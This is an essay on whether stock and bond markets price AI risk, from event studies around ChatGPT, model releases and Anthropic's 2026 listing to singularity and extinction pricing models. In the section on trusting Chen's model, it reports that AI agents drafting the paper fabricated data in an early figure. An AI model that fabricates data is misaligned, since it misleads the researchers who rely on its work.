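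A return of 20% a year is far too large to be the premium that ChatGPT's release created. If a share's discount rate is 8% and its price falls 5% because investors want a higher return, the discount rate has risen to about 8.4%. A lasting premium of 20 points would have cut the price by about 70%, and prices did not fall nearly that much in December 2022. Even if investors had expected to recover the whole 5% within two years, the premium would have been only about 2.5 points a year.

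Most of the gain must therefore have another source. Each side of the portfolio held only about 42 companies, so a few big winners could account for much of the gain. The AI boom may also have favoured companies that happened to have weak ratings. Ceccarelli and Wang note that the return ignores trading costs, and that its t-statistic, a little above 2, is below the 3 that stricter researchers require to accept a new risk factor.

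Their last test uses the removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on 17 November 2023, which they treat as a shock to confidence in AI safety that carried no news about productivity. Over four trading days, companies with a score one standard deviation higher had returns about half a percentage point higher, and the link was again stronger among highly exposed companies. But it is unclear whether investors saw the event as a safety scare. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The test adds some support, mainly because it shows the same pattern on a different date.

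### Share prices after AI incidents

A more direct approach looks at companies whose AI has already failed. Ceccarelli and Wang cite Guenzel and colleagues (2025) on the costs of such failures, but that paper, *AI personality extraction from faces*, is about the labour market. The studies that measure share price reactions are small or indirect.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they lowered the companies' value, especially at smaller companies. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) puts the average loss at 21%, but that average covers only five US companies. An 85% loss at one company and 5% losses at the other four would give the same average, so it is a poor guide to the loss from the next incident.

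*Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) examines 31 fines of at least €450,000 under the EU's data protection law, treating them as penalties for unethical AI, although many were for ordinary data-protection failures. Only three of the 31 companies had a statistically significant fall in share price, and one or two would be expected by chance. The authors conclude that shareholders regard fines as a cost of doing business.

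Two of the three falls are doubtful as well. The window for a €5 million fine on Google covers the stock market crash of March 2020. The study dates Amazon's €746 million fine to February 2022, but Amazon had disclosed it the previous July, so the window misses the market's reaction to the news. In any case, the fine was about 0.05% of Amazon's value, too small an effect for an event study to detect among daily movements of 1% or 2%. If the company pays little and outsiders bear the harm, correct pricing would produce no detectable reaction.

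Research on cyber incidents, which has far more data, gives reason for caution about small AI studies. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.89% for incidents between 2012 and 2022. The result looked highly significant under ordinary statistics, but they could not distinguish it from zero once they allowed for the extra volatility that incidents cause and for similar companies' shares moving together. Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. This agrees with the privacy result in the ChatGPT study and makes privacy the present-day AI harm with the best evidence of shareholder losses.

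A further difficulty is that news about one AI company often moves its whole industry, a problem that Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes in shareholder lawsuits for damages. If a company's shares fall 5% and pull its industry index down 2%, a researcher who uses that index as the benchmark will record a loss of only 3%. The distortion would be worst for frontier AI risk. If a serious accident brought the industry-wide backlash that Anthropic warned of in its S-1, a comparison with other developers might show almost no abnormal return at the company responsible.

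Investors react quickly when AI threatens a company's sales. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February 2026 as investors sold shares in companies that seemed likely to lose out to AI (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). Fortune (2026) traced that round of selling to Anthropic's release of productivity tools for lawyers and financial researchers, which drove down the shares of companies in those industries. Shareholders bear this kind of AI risk themselves, and it can arise without an accident.

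### AI investment and systematic risk

Some of the risk that AI adds to a company's shares comes from the company's success. Systematic risk, usually measured by beta, is the part of a share's risk that diversification cannot remove. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms’ Systematic Risk*, found that betas rise at companies that invest more in AI, as these companies come to resemble growth companies. A growth company's value depends heavily on future expansion, and the value investors place on that expansion rises and falls with the whole market.

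A higher beta can lower a valuation as much as an accident premium can. If a company's beta rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and investors demand five points a year for holding the market, its discount rate rises by half a point. A company worth 1,250 at a discount rate of 8% is then worth about 1,176 at 8.5%. An analyst who attributed that lower price to AI accidents would be mistaken.

The same researchers found in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (2025) that companies investing more in AI have steadier sales, earnings and cash flows. The findings are compatible because a company's operations can become steadier while its share price responds more strongly to the market. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) describes how growth opportunities lower the return that investors expect from companies exposed to AI, while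 uncertainty about regulation raises it. A study that measures only the total return cannot separate the two effects.

Rising betas barely affect the ChatGPT result, even though Ceccarelli and Wang estimated their betas before the release. The S&P 500 ended their window within about 1% of where it began, so a beta that was too low by 0.2 would shift the result by only about 0.2 percentage points.

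In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI announcements by European companies between 2015 and 2024. They found an average share return of −0.176% in the three days around an announcement. The fall is small and could reflect doubts about profits as easily as fear of harm from AI.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Investors could not buy shares in a listed company devoted mainly to building frontier models until Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, three and a half weeks after it published its warnings about catastrophe. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The first closing price valued the company at about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including shares it has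 yet to issue, for example to staff.

| Date (2026) | Price | |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | offer price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | first close |
| 20 November | $88.91 | close |
| 24 November | $81.91 | first close below the offer price |
| 25 November | $82.79 | close, after a low of $73.85 |
| 30 November | about $106 | close |
| 3 December | just over $121 | close, after a record $122.18 |

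Anthropic's share price rose 65% between its low on 25 November and its record high on 3 December, based on figures in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The company's published account of its risks was the same on both days.

Movements of this size would hide any reassessment of catastrophic risk. At a discount rate of 8%, an added 1% yearly chance that a company loses everything lowers its value by 11% if its profits stay level, and by 25% if they grow 5% a year forever. Anthropic's shares gained about 16% on 30 November.

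That day also shows how easily an event study could go wrong. An essay by Dario Amodei, in the news at the time, disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, for Anthropic's next top model. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), from a German investors' site, cites the investment publisher Motley Fool, which said the essay was not driving the price and pointed to a general recovery in AI shares. A researcher who looked only at the essay and the price might conclude that investors reward caution. The share had also traded for only six days before that, far too few to estimate its normal return, and Ceccarelli and Wang required at least 70.

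### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Anthropic listed while AI shares were falling. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 7% in six months, and linked the fall to worries that the stock market and financing boom around AI was overstretched. The newspaper also reported a warning from Ireland's central bank about the risks AI shares pose to the country. The next day the Nasdaq fell more than 3% at one point, erasing its gains for the year, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026).

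Market reports gave financial and political reasons for the moves in Anthropic's share price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) found no single proven cause for the slump, but listed the high valuation, an expected rise in interest rates, the prospect of early shareholders selling, and doubts about whether debt-funded AI spending would earn enough. The National mentioned infrastructure costs and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) credited Huang's return on 23 November with helping to start the rally. Reports that raised regulation as a worry treated it mainly as a threat to growth. They described fear of the technology itself as something investors had brushed aside, as in KSL's headline *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*, which adds "despite fears that AI is running amok".

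These are reasons to worry about a bubble. Journalists' explanations of daily price movements are often guesses, but they offer little support for the view that markets are starting to price in the dangers of AI. The recovery is equally poor evidence that investors consider those dangers small.

The bubble risk is easier to estimate. To give its owners 8% a year, a company worth $1.27 trillion needs profits of about $100 billion a year forever, starting now, or more if they come later. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its profits may well grow enough to justify its price, but analysts disagree widely about what the shares are worth. Before trading began, PitchBook, a financial data company, estimated them at $79, and the most optimistic analyst has since set a target of $300.

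A fall would also spread to other companies. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which supply Anthropic with hardware and data centres, helped lead a $26 billion private purchase of its shares alongside the listing. Alphabet, Google's parent, recorded a gain of $99 billion on its investments in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third, and Amazon's results also rise and fall with the value of its Anthropic stake. An index fund that holds all of these companies is less diversified against an AI slump than its list of holdings suggests.

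Some early Anthropic shareholders may be free to sell from 15 December. If the company reports a safety incident that week and its share price falls, no event study could rule out the extra supply of shares as the cause.

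## Testing interest rates for expectations of transformative AI

Anthropic's first weeks of trading showed that a single share is a poor guide to whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. Even the price of an index of AI shares depends on other expectations too, such as which companies will earn the profits. Economists who want a clearer measure look at government bonds.

### Why bonds are a cleaner test than shares

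A government bond promises fixed payments. If the government is certain to pay, the bond's price changes only when investors change the return they require for waiting. A share's price also depends on profits, and the two influences can conflict. As Chow and colleagues point out, a boom would raise companies' profits but also the rate at which investors discount them. Shareholders might also miss out on the profits from transformative AI, because its developer might be unlisted, might have promised to give away profits above a cap, or might be nationalised. Extinction would make every share worthless, so high share prices can reflect expectations of a boom but not of extinction.

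The relevant rate is the real interest rate, the return after inflation. The US Treasury sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the yearly return to a buyer who holds the bond until it matures, measures the real rate directly. When a bond's price rises, its yield falls.

People save to move money from good years to worse ones. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. Either belief, if enough people hold it, shrinks the supply of savings, and borrowers have to offer a higher rate. The standard equation is

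r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²V

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (the return people want merely for waiting), g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The yearly chance of extinction is δ, and V is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. (The last term is exact if growth follows a lognormal distribution and g is the average of its logarithm.)

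Suppose γ is 1 (log utility), so that someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. With 1% impatience and 2% growth, the one-year real rate is about 3.0%. Now suppose the economy has a 5% chance of growing 30% next year instead. A lender weights each outcome by how much a dollar would be worth in it, so 1 + r = 1.01/(0.95/1.02 + 0.05/1.30), and the rate rises to about 4.1%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 1% chance of extinction, then 1 + r = 1.01 × 1.02/0.99, which also gives a rate of about 4.1%. The rate alone therefore cannot show whether investors see a chance of explosive growth or of extinction.

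Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves against a bad year. If growth is equally likely to be 12% or −8%, it still averages 2%, but the one-year rate falls to about 2.0%. Fear of a severe AI disaster that most people would survive can lower the rate on safe bonds in a similar way, whereas fear of extinction raises it.

### The gap between forecasts and rates

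Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts into this equation, which give transformative AI a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed that if it arrived, there was a 15% chance it would cause extinction and an 85% chance it would raise growth to 30% a year. With these inputs, the 30-year real rate should have been 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

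The equation gives too high a rate even without AI, so the useful figure is the difference of about three percentage points. It depends mostly on timing:

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

Real interest rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never risen above 5%, so investors were not expecting transformative AI within ten years. Chow and colleagues thought investors were more likely to be right than badly wrong, because traders have strong incentives to use available information. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, traders seem to have identified the responsible contractor before any official finding. But those traders learned within months whether they were right, while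 investors forecasting the 2040s have far less chance to find out or to profit.

The argument also needs evidence that real rates follow growth expectations. Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional growth forecasts in many countries. Where the forecast was one percentage point higher, the yield on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher. When forecasts changed, rates moved in the same direction by an average of about half a point for each point of growth. But rates followed forecasts only loosely, with changes in growth forecasts explaining a tenth or less of the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues also excluded cases where a country's growth forecast had moved by more than half a point between surveys, so the argument extrapolates from small changes to a jump of 28 points.

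The evidence on extinction risk is weaker still, because nobody can measure how the risk has varied. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they do not show how the bond market would react.

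Interest rates are a particularly weak test of extinction risk alone. Amodei's 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, spread evenly over 30 years, is between about 0.35% and just under 1% a year, which should raise the 30-year real rate by about the same number of percentage points. US 30-year real rates rose by two percentage points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve's response. Even if investors fully shared Amodei's fears, the effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary movements in rates. Low rates are good evidence that investors did not expect an imminent boom, but they don't show whether investors have under-priced frontier AI risk.

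### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen since then. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, tracks the real rate that investors expect to prevail for five years starting five years from now. By about mid-2026, that rate was roughly one percentage point higher than in January 2023. In Chow and colleagues' model, a rise of that size in the 30-year rate would correspond to a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

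Ordinary causes could explain all of the rise in interest rates. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete for the same savings as everyone else, which raises rates even if lenders expect AI to be no more revolutionary than earlier technologies. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes this upward pressure and notes that weaker housing investment has offset it for now. AI-related price increases and spending by people whose shares have gained value also push rates up. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, a central banker suggested that AI investment may have raised the neutral rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The speaker thought this could reverse once the productivity gains arrive, or if more of the income goes to the well-off.

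The Federal Reserve's decisions also make it harder to infer expectations of AI from interest rates. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) reports an argument by Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, that the right policy depends on whether people expect the boom. If they do, he argues, they spend the gains in advance, and the Fed should be readier to raise rates. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not appeared in interest rates.

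### Yields around model releases

Because so much else affects the level of interest rates, researchers have instead studied how bonds move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is an event study of 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 version covers November 2022 to December 2025 and uses Treasury bonds with maturities of one to 30 years and TIPS with maturities of two to 20 years.

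Yields fell around AI model releases, whereas they should have risen if investors took each release as a step towards a boom or extinction. The average drop exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, enough to raise the price of a 20-year bond by about 2%. It started 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers had early access, and lasted about six weeks.

To see whether chance could explain the drop, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. In a window of 15 trading days either side of the release, the random dates produced changes as extreme as the real one about 1% of the time or less for Treasury bonds of five years and longer. Correcting for testing many bonds at once raised the probability to 3.9%. With 30 days either side, the corrected probability was 13%, above the usual 5%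 threshold. A second test, which kept the releases in place and slid the bond data backwards and forwards in time, gave corrected probabilities of 8% and 15%.

They then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group and did not detectably change around the second. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no consistent pattern around either.

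### Why a fall in yields is ambiguous

Taken literally, the equation offers two main explanations for the fall. Investors may have lowered their growth forecasts, come to think extreme outcomes were less likely, or both. Extreme outcomes here are extinction and an economy so rich that money no longer matters, since either would make a future payment useless to its owner. In a simplified model with γ set to 2, Andrews and Farboodi found that the average release would correspond to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Greater uncertainty about growth explained almost none of the fall.

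These numbers are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, for example from 2% to about 0.5%. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Unless investors raised their estimates again between releases, that chance must have started at 2.93% or more, which is about a 59% chance over 30 years.

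Less fear of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, because extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless. If the chance of surviving to the tenth year rises from 90% to 91%, the price of both kinds of ten-year bond should rise by the same 1.1%. At longer maturities, however, ordinary Treasury bonds gained relative to TIPS around the releases, though the change was only marginally significant.

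Yields would fall in the same way if the gains from AI went mostly to people other than the savers who buy bonds. With log utility and 1% impatience, savers who expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year will lend at a real rate of about zero, however fast the economy grows. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which transformative AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go largely to people who hold risky assets.

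*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In its model, households' wealth determines how much AI labour they will control, and expecting this pushes interest rates up before the technology arrives. Maresca derived both results from reasonable assumptions, which shows how much depends on who receives the gains. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the objection about inequality, replying that the wealthy carry the most weight in asset prices and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting most people. This reply is weaker if the wealthy mostly hold shares and leave safe bonds to others.

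Two other explanations for the fall in yields do not depend on expectations of slower growth. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so an AI boom that enriches them could increase the supply of savings. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, making Treasury bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the tax explanation, because the cost of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. PIMCO takes it more seriously, and attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds.

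| What investors come to expect | Effect on long-term real yields |
|---|---|
| Faster growth that most savers share | up |
| A higher chance of extinction | up |
| More borrowing for data centres | up |
| Less certain incomes | down |
| A disaster that most people survive | down |
| Gains that go mainly to wealthy savers | down |
| Sounder government finances | down |

Andrews and Farboodi have become more cautious in interpreting their result. In the first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), they studied 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, found an average fall of more than 0.12 points, and concluded that new models had made investors expect less growth, fear extinction less, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* reproduced a later abstract under the one-word answer "No". The 2026 version doubled the number of dates and confirmed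 the fall, but did not settle its cause. It concludes that investors "may take seriously" the possibility of transformative AI, and leaves open what they expect it to do.

### What a few dozen dates can show

The fall in yields depends on which dates count as AI news. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across both kinds, the change was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with the split Andrews and Farboodi report. Andrews and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek in one check, and yields still fell around good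 news, though less significantly.

If open models spread the gains from AI more widely, the opposite movements would make sense. Investors would expect an open release to make most savers richer and a closed one to benefit mainly the owners of AI companies. Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of model happened to come out at different points in the interest-rate cycle.

Many of the release dates are also close together. Sixteen of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 fall in 2025, so with windows of 30 trading days on each side, an average trading day that year fell within nearly four windows. The statistical method can divide a day's movement among four releases only by assuming that every release has the same effect. Other news also falls within the windows. GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed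 into safe bonds. Leaving out any single date makes little difference to the result, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

PIMCO used 43 release days since January 2023, from the same four developers and DeepSeek. The forward real rate fell by a total of about one percentage point on those days but rose by about one point over the whole period, so it rose by about two points on all other days. The fall averages only 0.023 points per release day. If the rate typically moves 0.06 points a day, the total for 43 random days would typically be about 0.4 points away from zero, so a full point is unusual but not extraordinary. PIMCO did not compare its total with that of random days. Many of its dates are also in Andrews and Farboodi's sample, so its result is only partly independent support.

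PIMCO also has a financial interest in the question. It manages bond portfolios, which gain when yields fall, and it describes AI as "bond-bullish" over the medium term. This does not cast doubt on its arithmetic, but it is a reason to give more weight to academic work that reports failed tests as well as successful ones.

### Betting against the market on AI timelines

Chow and colleagues suggested that anyone who expected transformative AI soon and accepted their argument should bet on real rates rising. The simplest way is to sell borrowed long-term bonds and buy them back later at a lower price. They noted that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had publicly described making such a bet on 30-year government bonds. A common rule of thumb estimates the change in a bond's price by multiplying the change in yield by the bond's duration, a measure of how sensitive its price is to yields.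 By this rule, a three-point rise would cut the price of a bond with a 20-year duration by 60%, but the rule overstates the loss from a large rise in yields. A 20-year bond with a single payment at the end would lose about 44% if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors could gain about $1 trillion from the correction in US Treasury bonds alone.

The trade can fail even if the forecast about AI is correct. If yields first fell from 1.6% to 0.6%, the price of that 20-year bond would rise by about 22%, and a trader without the cash to cover the loss would have to close the position before rates recovered. Yields have mostly fallen around model releases. Forward rates have risen by about a percentage point since January 2023, which would have helped such a trader, but by PIMCO's count the rise came on days when the leading developers released nothing, so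 the profit would not confirm the theory.

A second difficulty is that traders would receive their profits when the money is worth least to them. In a boom, a trader whose income has risen tenfold would, with log utility, value each extra dollar a tenth as much as before. If an AI system caused extinction suddenly, markets might never correct, and nobody could spend the profits if they did. To get around this, Chow and colleagues proposed borrowing at low rates now and spending the money at once, for instance on AI safety research. A borrower who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and pays no interest expects to repay only half the loan. This works whether or not the market corrects, but few people or charities can borrow large sums for decades at anything near the government's rate.

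These obstacles weaken the claim that low rates prove investors right. Prices reflect a belief when the people who hold it can profit from acting on it, but here they may be unable to wait for the payoff, collect it or use the money. It is also uncertain which way to bet. In Maresca's later model, the safe rate falls even though transformative AI arrives and growth soars, so someone who correctly forecast the technology would lose by betting against bonds. Investors must therefore forecast who will own the gains from AI as well as when they will come.

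## Valuing AI shares when a singularity is possible

Share prices also depend on who ends up owning the gains from AI. AI shares may be expensive partly because investors are afraid of AI. If so, an analyst would be wrong to take a high price as a sign that investors are relaxed about it.

### Shares as insurance against displacement

A translator may expect AI to halve what clients pay. Shares in companies that sell AI would probably rise if that happened, so the translator might buy them even at a price that their average future dividends don't justify. Homeowners do the same when they buy fire insurance, which costs more than it pays out on average and pays nothing in most years.

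A general version of this idea is older than ChatGPT. In *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012), innovation raises total output but harms existing workers and investors, because new firms take business from old ones and older workers' skills lose value. The working paper behind the article, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2009), explains that investors cannot simply buy protection because most of the profits go to future inventors, and nobody can buy shares today in firms that do not exist yet.

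Investors can instead buy shares in existing companies that are likely to invent something themselves. These "growth" shares lose less from innovation than other shares do, so investors pay more for them and accept lower average returns. This is one explanation for why growth shares tend to return less than cheaper "value" shares. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) add in *Drifting apart* that the gains from new firms go to a small part of the population, which makes new firms a risk for the ordinary investor.

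### Chen's model step by step

*Hedging the Singularity*, by Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board, applies the idea to AI. In its model, a household lives partly on wages and also owns listed shares. The economy grows by 2% in a normal year. Each year there is also a probability p of a singularity, a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total output by 50% but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption then falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its previous level. The rest of the output goes to the owners of private AI capital, such as founders' stakes, which the household cannot buy. It can buy listed AI shares, whose portion of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% in a singularity. With probability ξ, the singularity causes human extinction, and no asset pays out again.

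The model's main output is the price-dividend ratio, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend:

P/D = A/(1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ]

Here β is the weight the household puts on next year relative to this one (0.96), g is normal growth (2%), and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (4). In a singularity, output rises by η (50%), the household keeps a fraction φ (0.5) of its share of output, and dividends on the stock grow by a factor Γ. A is what next year's dividend is worth to the household for each dollar of this year's. The dividend after that is worth A², and all future dividends together are worth A/(1 − A).

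For shares outside AI, with p at 1% and no extinction risk, the calculation needs only a pocket calculator.

1. The first part of A is 0.96 × 1.02^(−3), or 0.9046.
2. A household that has lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra dollar 0.75^(−4) = 3.16 times as much as it otherwise would.
3. The non-AI portion of dividends shrinks by a fifth while output grows by half, so Γ is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.
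4. The bracket is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.0279, which makes A equal to 0.9299.
5. The ratio is 0.9299/0.0701, or about 13.3.

For AI shares, Γ is (0.32/0.15) × 1.5 = 3.2, and the same formula gives a ratio of about 76. This is far too high because the formula assumes that every later singularity would also multiply AI dividends by 3.2. Once AI companies pay 32% of all dividends, the next singularity would multiply their dividends by only about 2.1. In the table, Chen therefore works through the possible singularities one at a time and gets 26.5.

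This result can be checked using the market as a whole. All shares together pay out all of the economy's consumption, which always grows by a factor of 1.5 in a singularity, so the formula is exact for the whole market and gives a ratio of 15.25. Non-AI shares pay 85% of dividends and have a ratio of 13.26, so the AI ratio must be (15.25 − 0.85 × 13.26)/0.15, or 26.5.

The next table puts these results beside four other cases, worked out in the same way, that separate the effects of fear and growth.

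| Yearly chance of a singularity, and what it does | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1%, household's consumption unchanged | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| 1%, household loses a quarter | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, household loses a quarter, or extinction in 20% of cases | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 1%, always extinction | 8.6 | 8.6 |

AI shares can be expensive because investors fear displacement by AI. Faster dividend growth alone raises the AI ratio from 9.5 to 11.8, and fear of displacement accounts for the rest of the rise to 26.5. Fear of extinction lowers every ratio.

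### How far to trust the model

AI agents generated most of this paper. Chen wrote a preface and most of an appendix, gave the agents a page-and-a-half outline and 25 automated tests, chose the best of five drafts, and then corrected a few errors by hand. The tests caught fabricated data in the opening figure of early drafts, but they did not catch every error. Chen reports that Proposition 3, which concerns households that would rather block AI than risk displacement, is incorrect as specified because the outline should have left extinction risk out of that part. The proposition holds once extinction is excluded. The price ratios don't depend on it, and a check by hand found no errors in them.

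The model's assumptions are more doubtful than its arithmetic. It assumes that dividends on listed shares equal everything the economy consumes, which leaves no separate place for wages or private AI profits. Chen also fixes the household's loss regardless of how many AI shares it owns. A household that owned many should lose less in a singularity, and would then pay less for additional shares as insurance. The results are also very sensitive to the size of the loss. In one of the paper's examples, output rises tenfold, the household keeps a twentieth of its former share of output, and the price of AI shares becomes infinite.

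More basically, listed AI shares might not gain from a singularity at all. If their portion of dividends stayed at 15% afterwards, AI and non-AI shares would both trade at about 15.3 times dividends, with no premium for AI. Unlisted companies might take the profits instead. In Gârleanu and Panageas's model (*Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, 2022), more disruption makes the shares of existing listed companies riskier and pushes investors towards other assets, such as bonds. In Chen's model, even a listed company with nothing to do with AI pays 20% more in dividends after the singularity, which seems optimistic for businesses that AI could displace, such as translation agencies.

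The price-dividend ratios in Chen's table are also unrealistic, as all are well below that of the S&P 500, which traded at more than 70 times its dividends at the end of 2024. The comparison between AI shares and other shares is more useful. At yearly singularity chances of 0.5% to 1%, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is 1.3 to 2 times that of other shares.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

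Chen took the link between growth and extinction from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Jones observes that an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous, and asks when society should accept the risk of extinction in return for growth.

In Jones's simplest version, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a fixed chance of extinction each year. A typical estimate of the value of a year of life in the United States is about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. Society should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction rate. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the limit is 10, so society should continue for now. If it is 2%, the limit is 5, and society should stop at once. Jones calls both rates "completely made up" and uses them to show how sharply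 the answer can change.

How long society should accept a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and the best choice is to continue for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit however high income rises, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

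Even a singularity that made everyone infinitely rich would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 7.1% at γ = 2 and 2.6% at γ = 3. If the same technology also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 30% at γ = 2 and 27% at γ = 3, because a longer life and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of benefit.

Chen's household has a risk aversion (γ) of 4, for which Jones's formula puts the highest acceptable extinction risk at about 1.3%. In Chen's example, a singularity has a 20% chance of causing human extinction, yet AI shares trade at 20.5 times dividends and other shares at 12.0. By Jones's standard, investors who pay that premium should want to stop AI unless it also made their lives much longer. They can consistently want this and still buy the shares, because one investor's refusal to buy would not make a singularity less likely. Each investor takes the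 odds as given and buys AI shares as insurance against a singularity that people survive.

### Why extinction cannot be fully priced

What someone will pay for an asset depends on how much it pays in each possible future and how much an extra dollar would be worth there. In Chen's displacement event the dollar is worth 3.16 times as much as usual, which is why the insurance is expensive. After an extinction the asset pays nothing and nobody is left to value a dollar. Chen's preface concedes that consumption in that case is better treated as undefined than as zero. (Zero consumption would make the value of a dollar infinite, and the formula would have to multiply infinity by a payout of zero.)

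Other contracts fail for the same reason. A put option on AI shares protects its buyer only if both the buyer and the seller survive. Someone who bets against a developer's shares profits if other investors become frightened before a catastrophe, but not from the catastrophe itself. Selling the shares doesn't protect an investor either, since someone who owns only farmland is in the same danger as someone who owns only AI companies. Investors therefore have no reason to demand extra return for holding shares in the companies that create the risk.

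The remaining effect is a reduction for dividends that may never be paid. The last row of the table shows that a 1% yearly chance of extinction cuts the ratio of every share from 9.5 to 8.6, almost exactly as much as an extra percentage point on the discount rate would. The reduction is the same for an AI developer and a brewery if their profits are expected to grow at the same rate.

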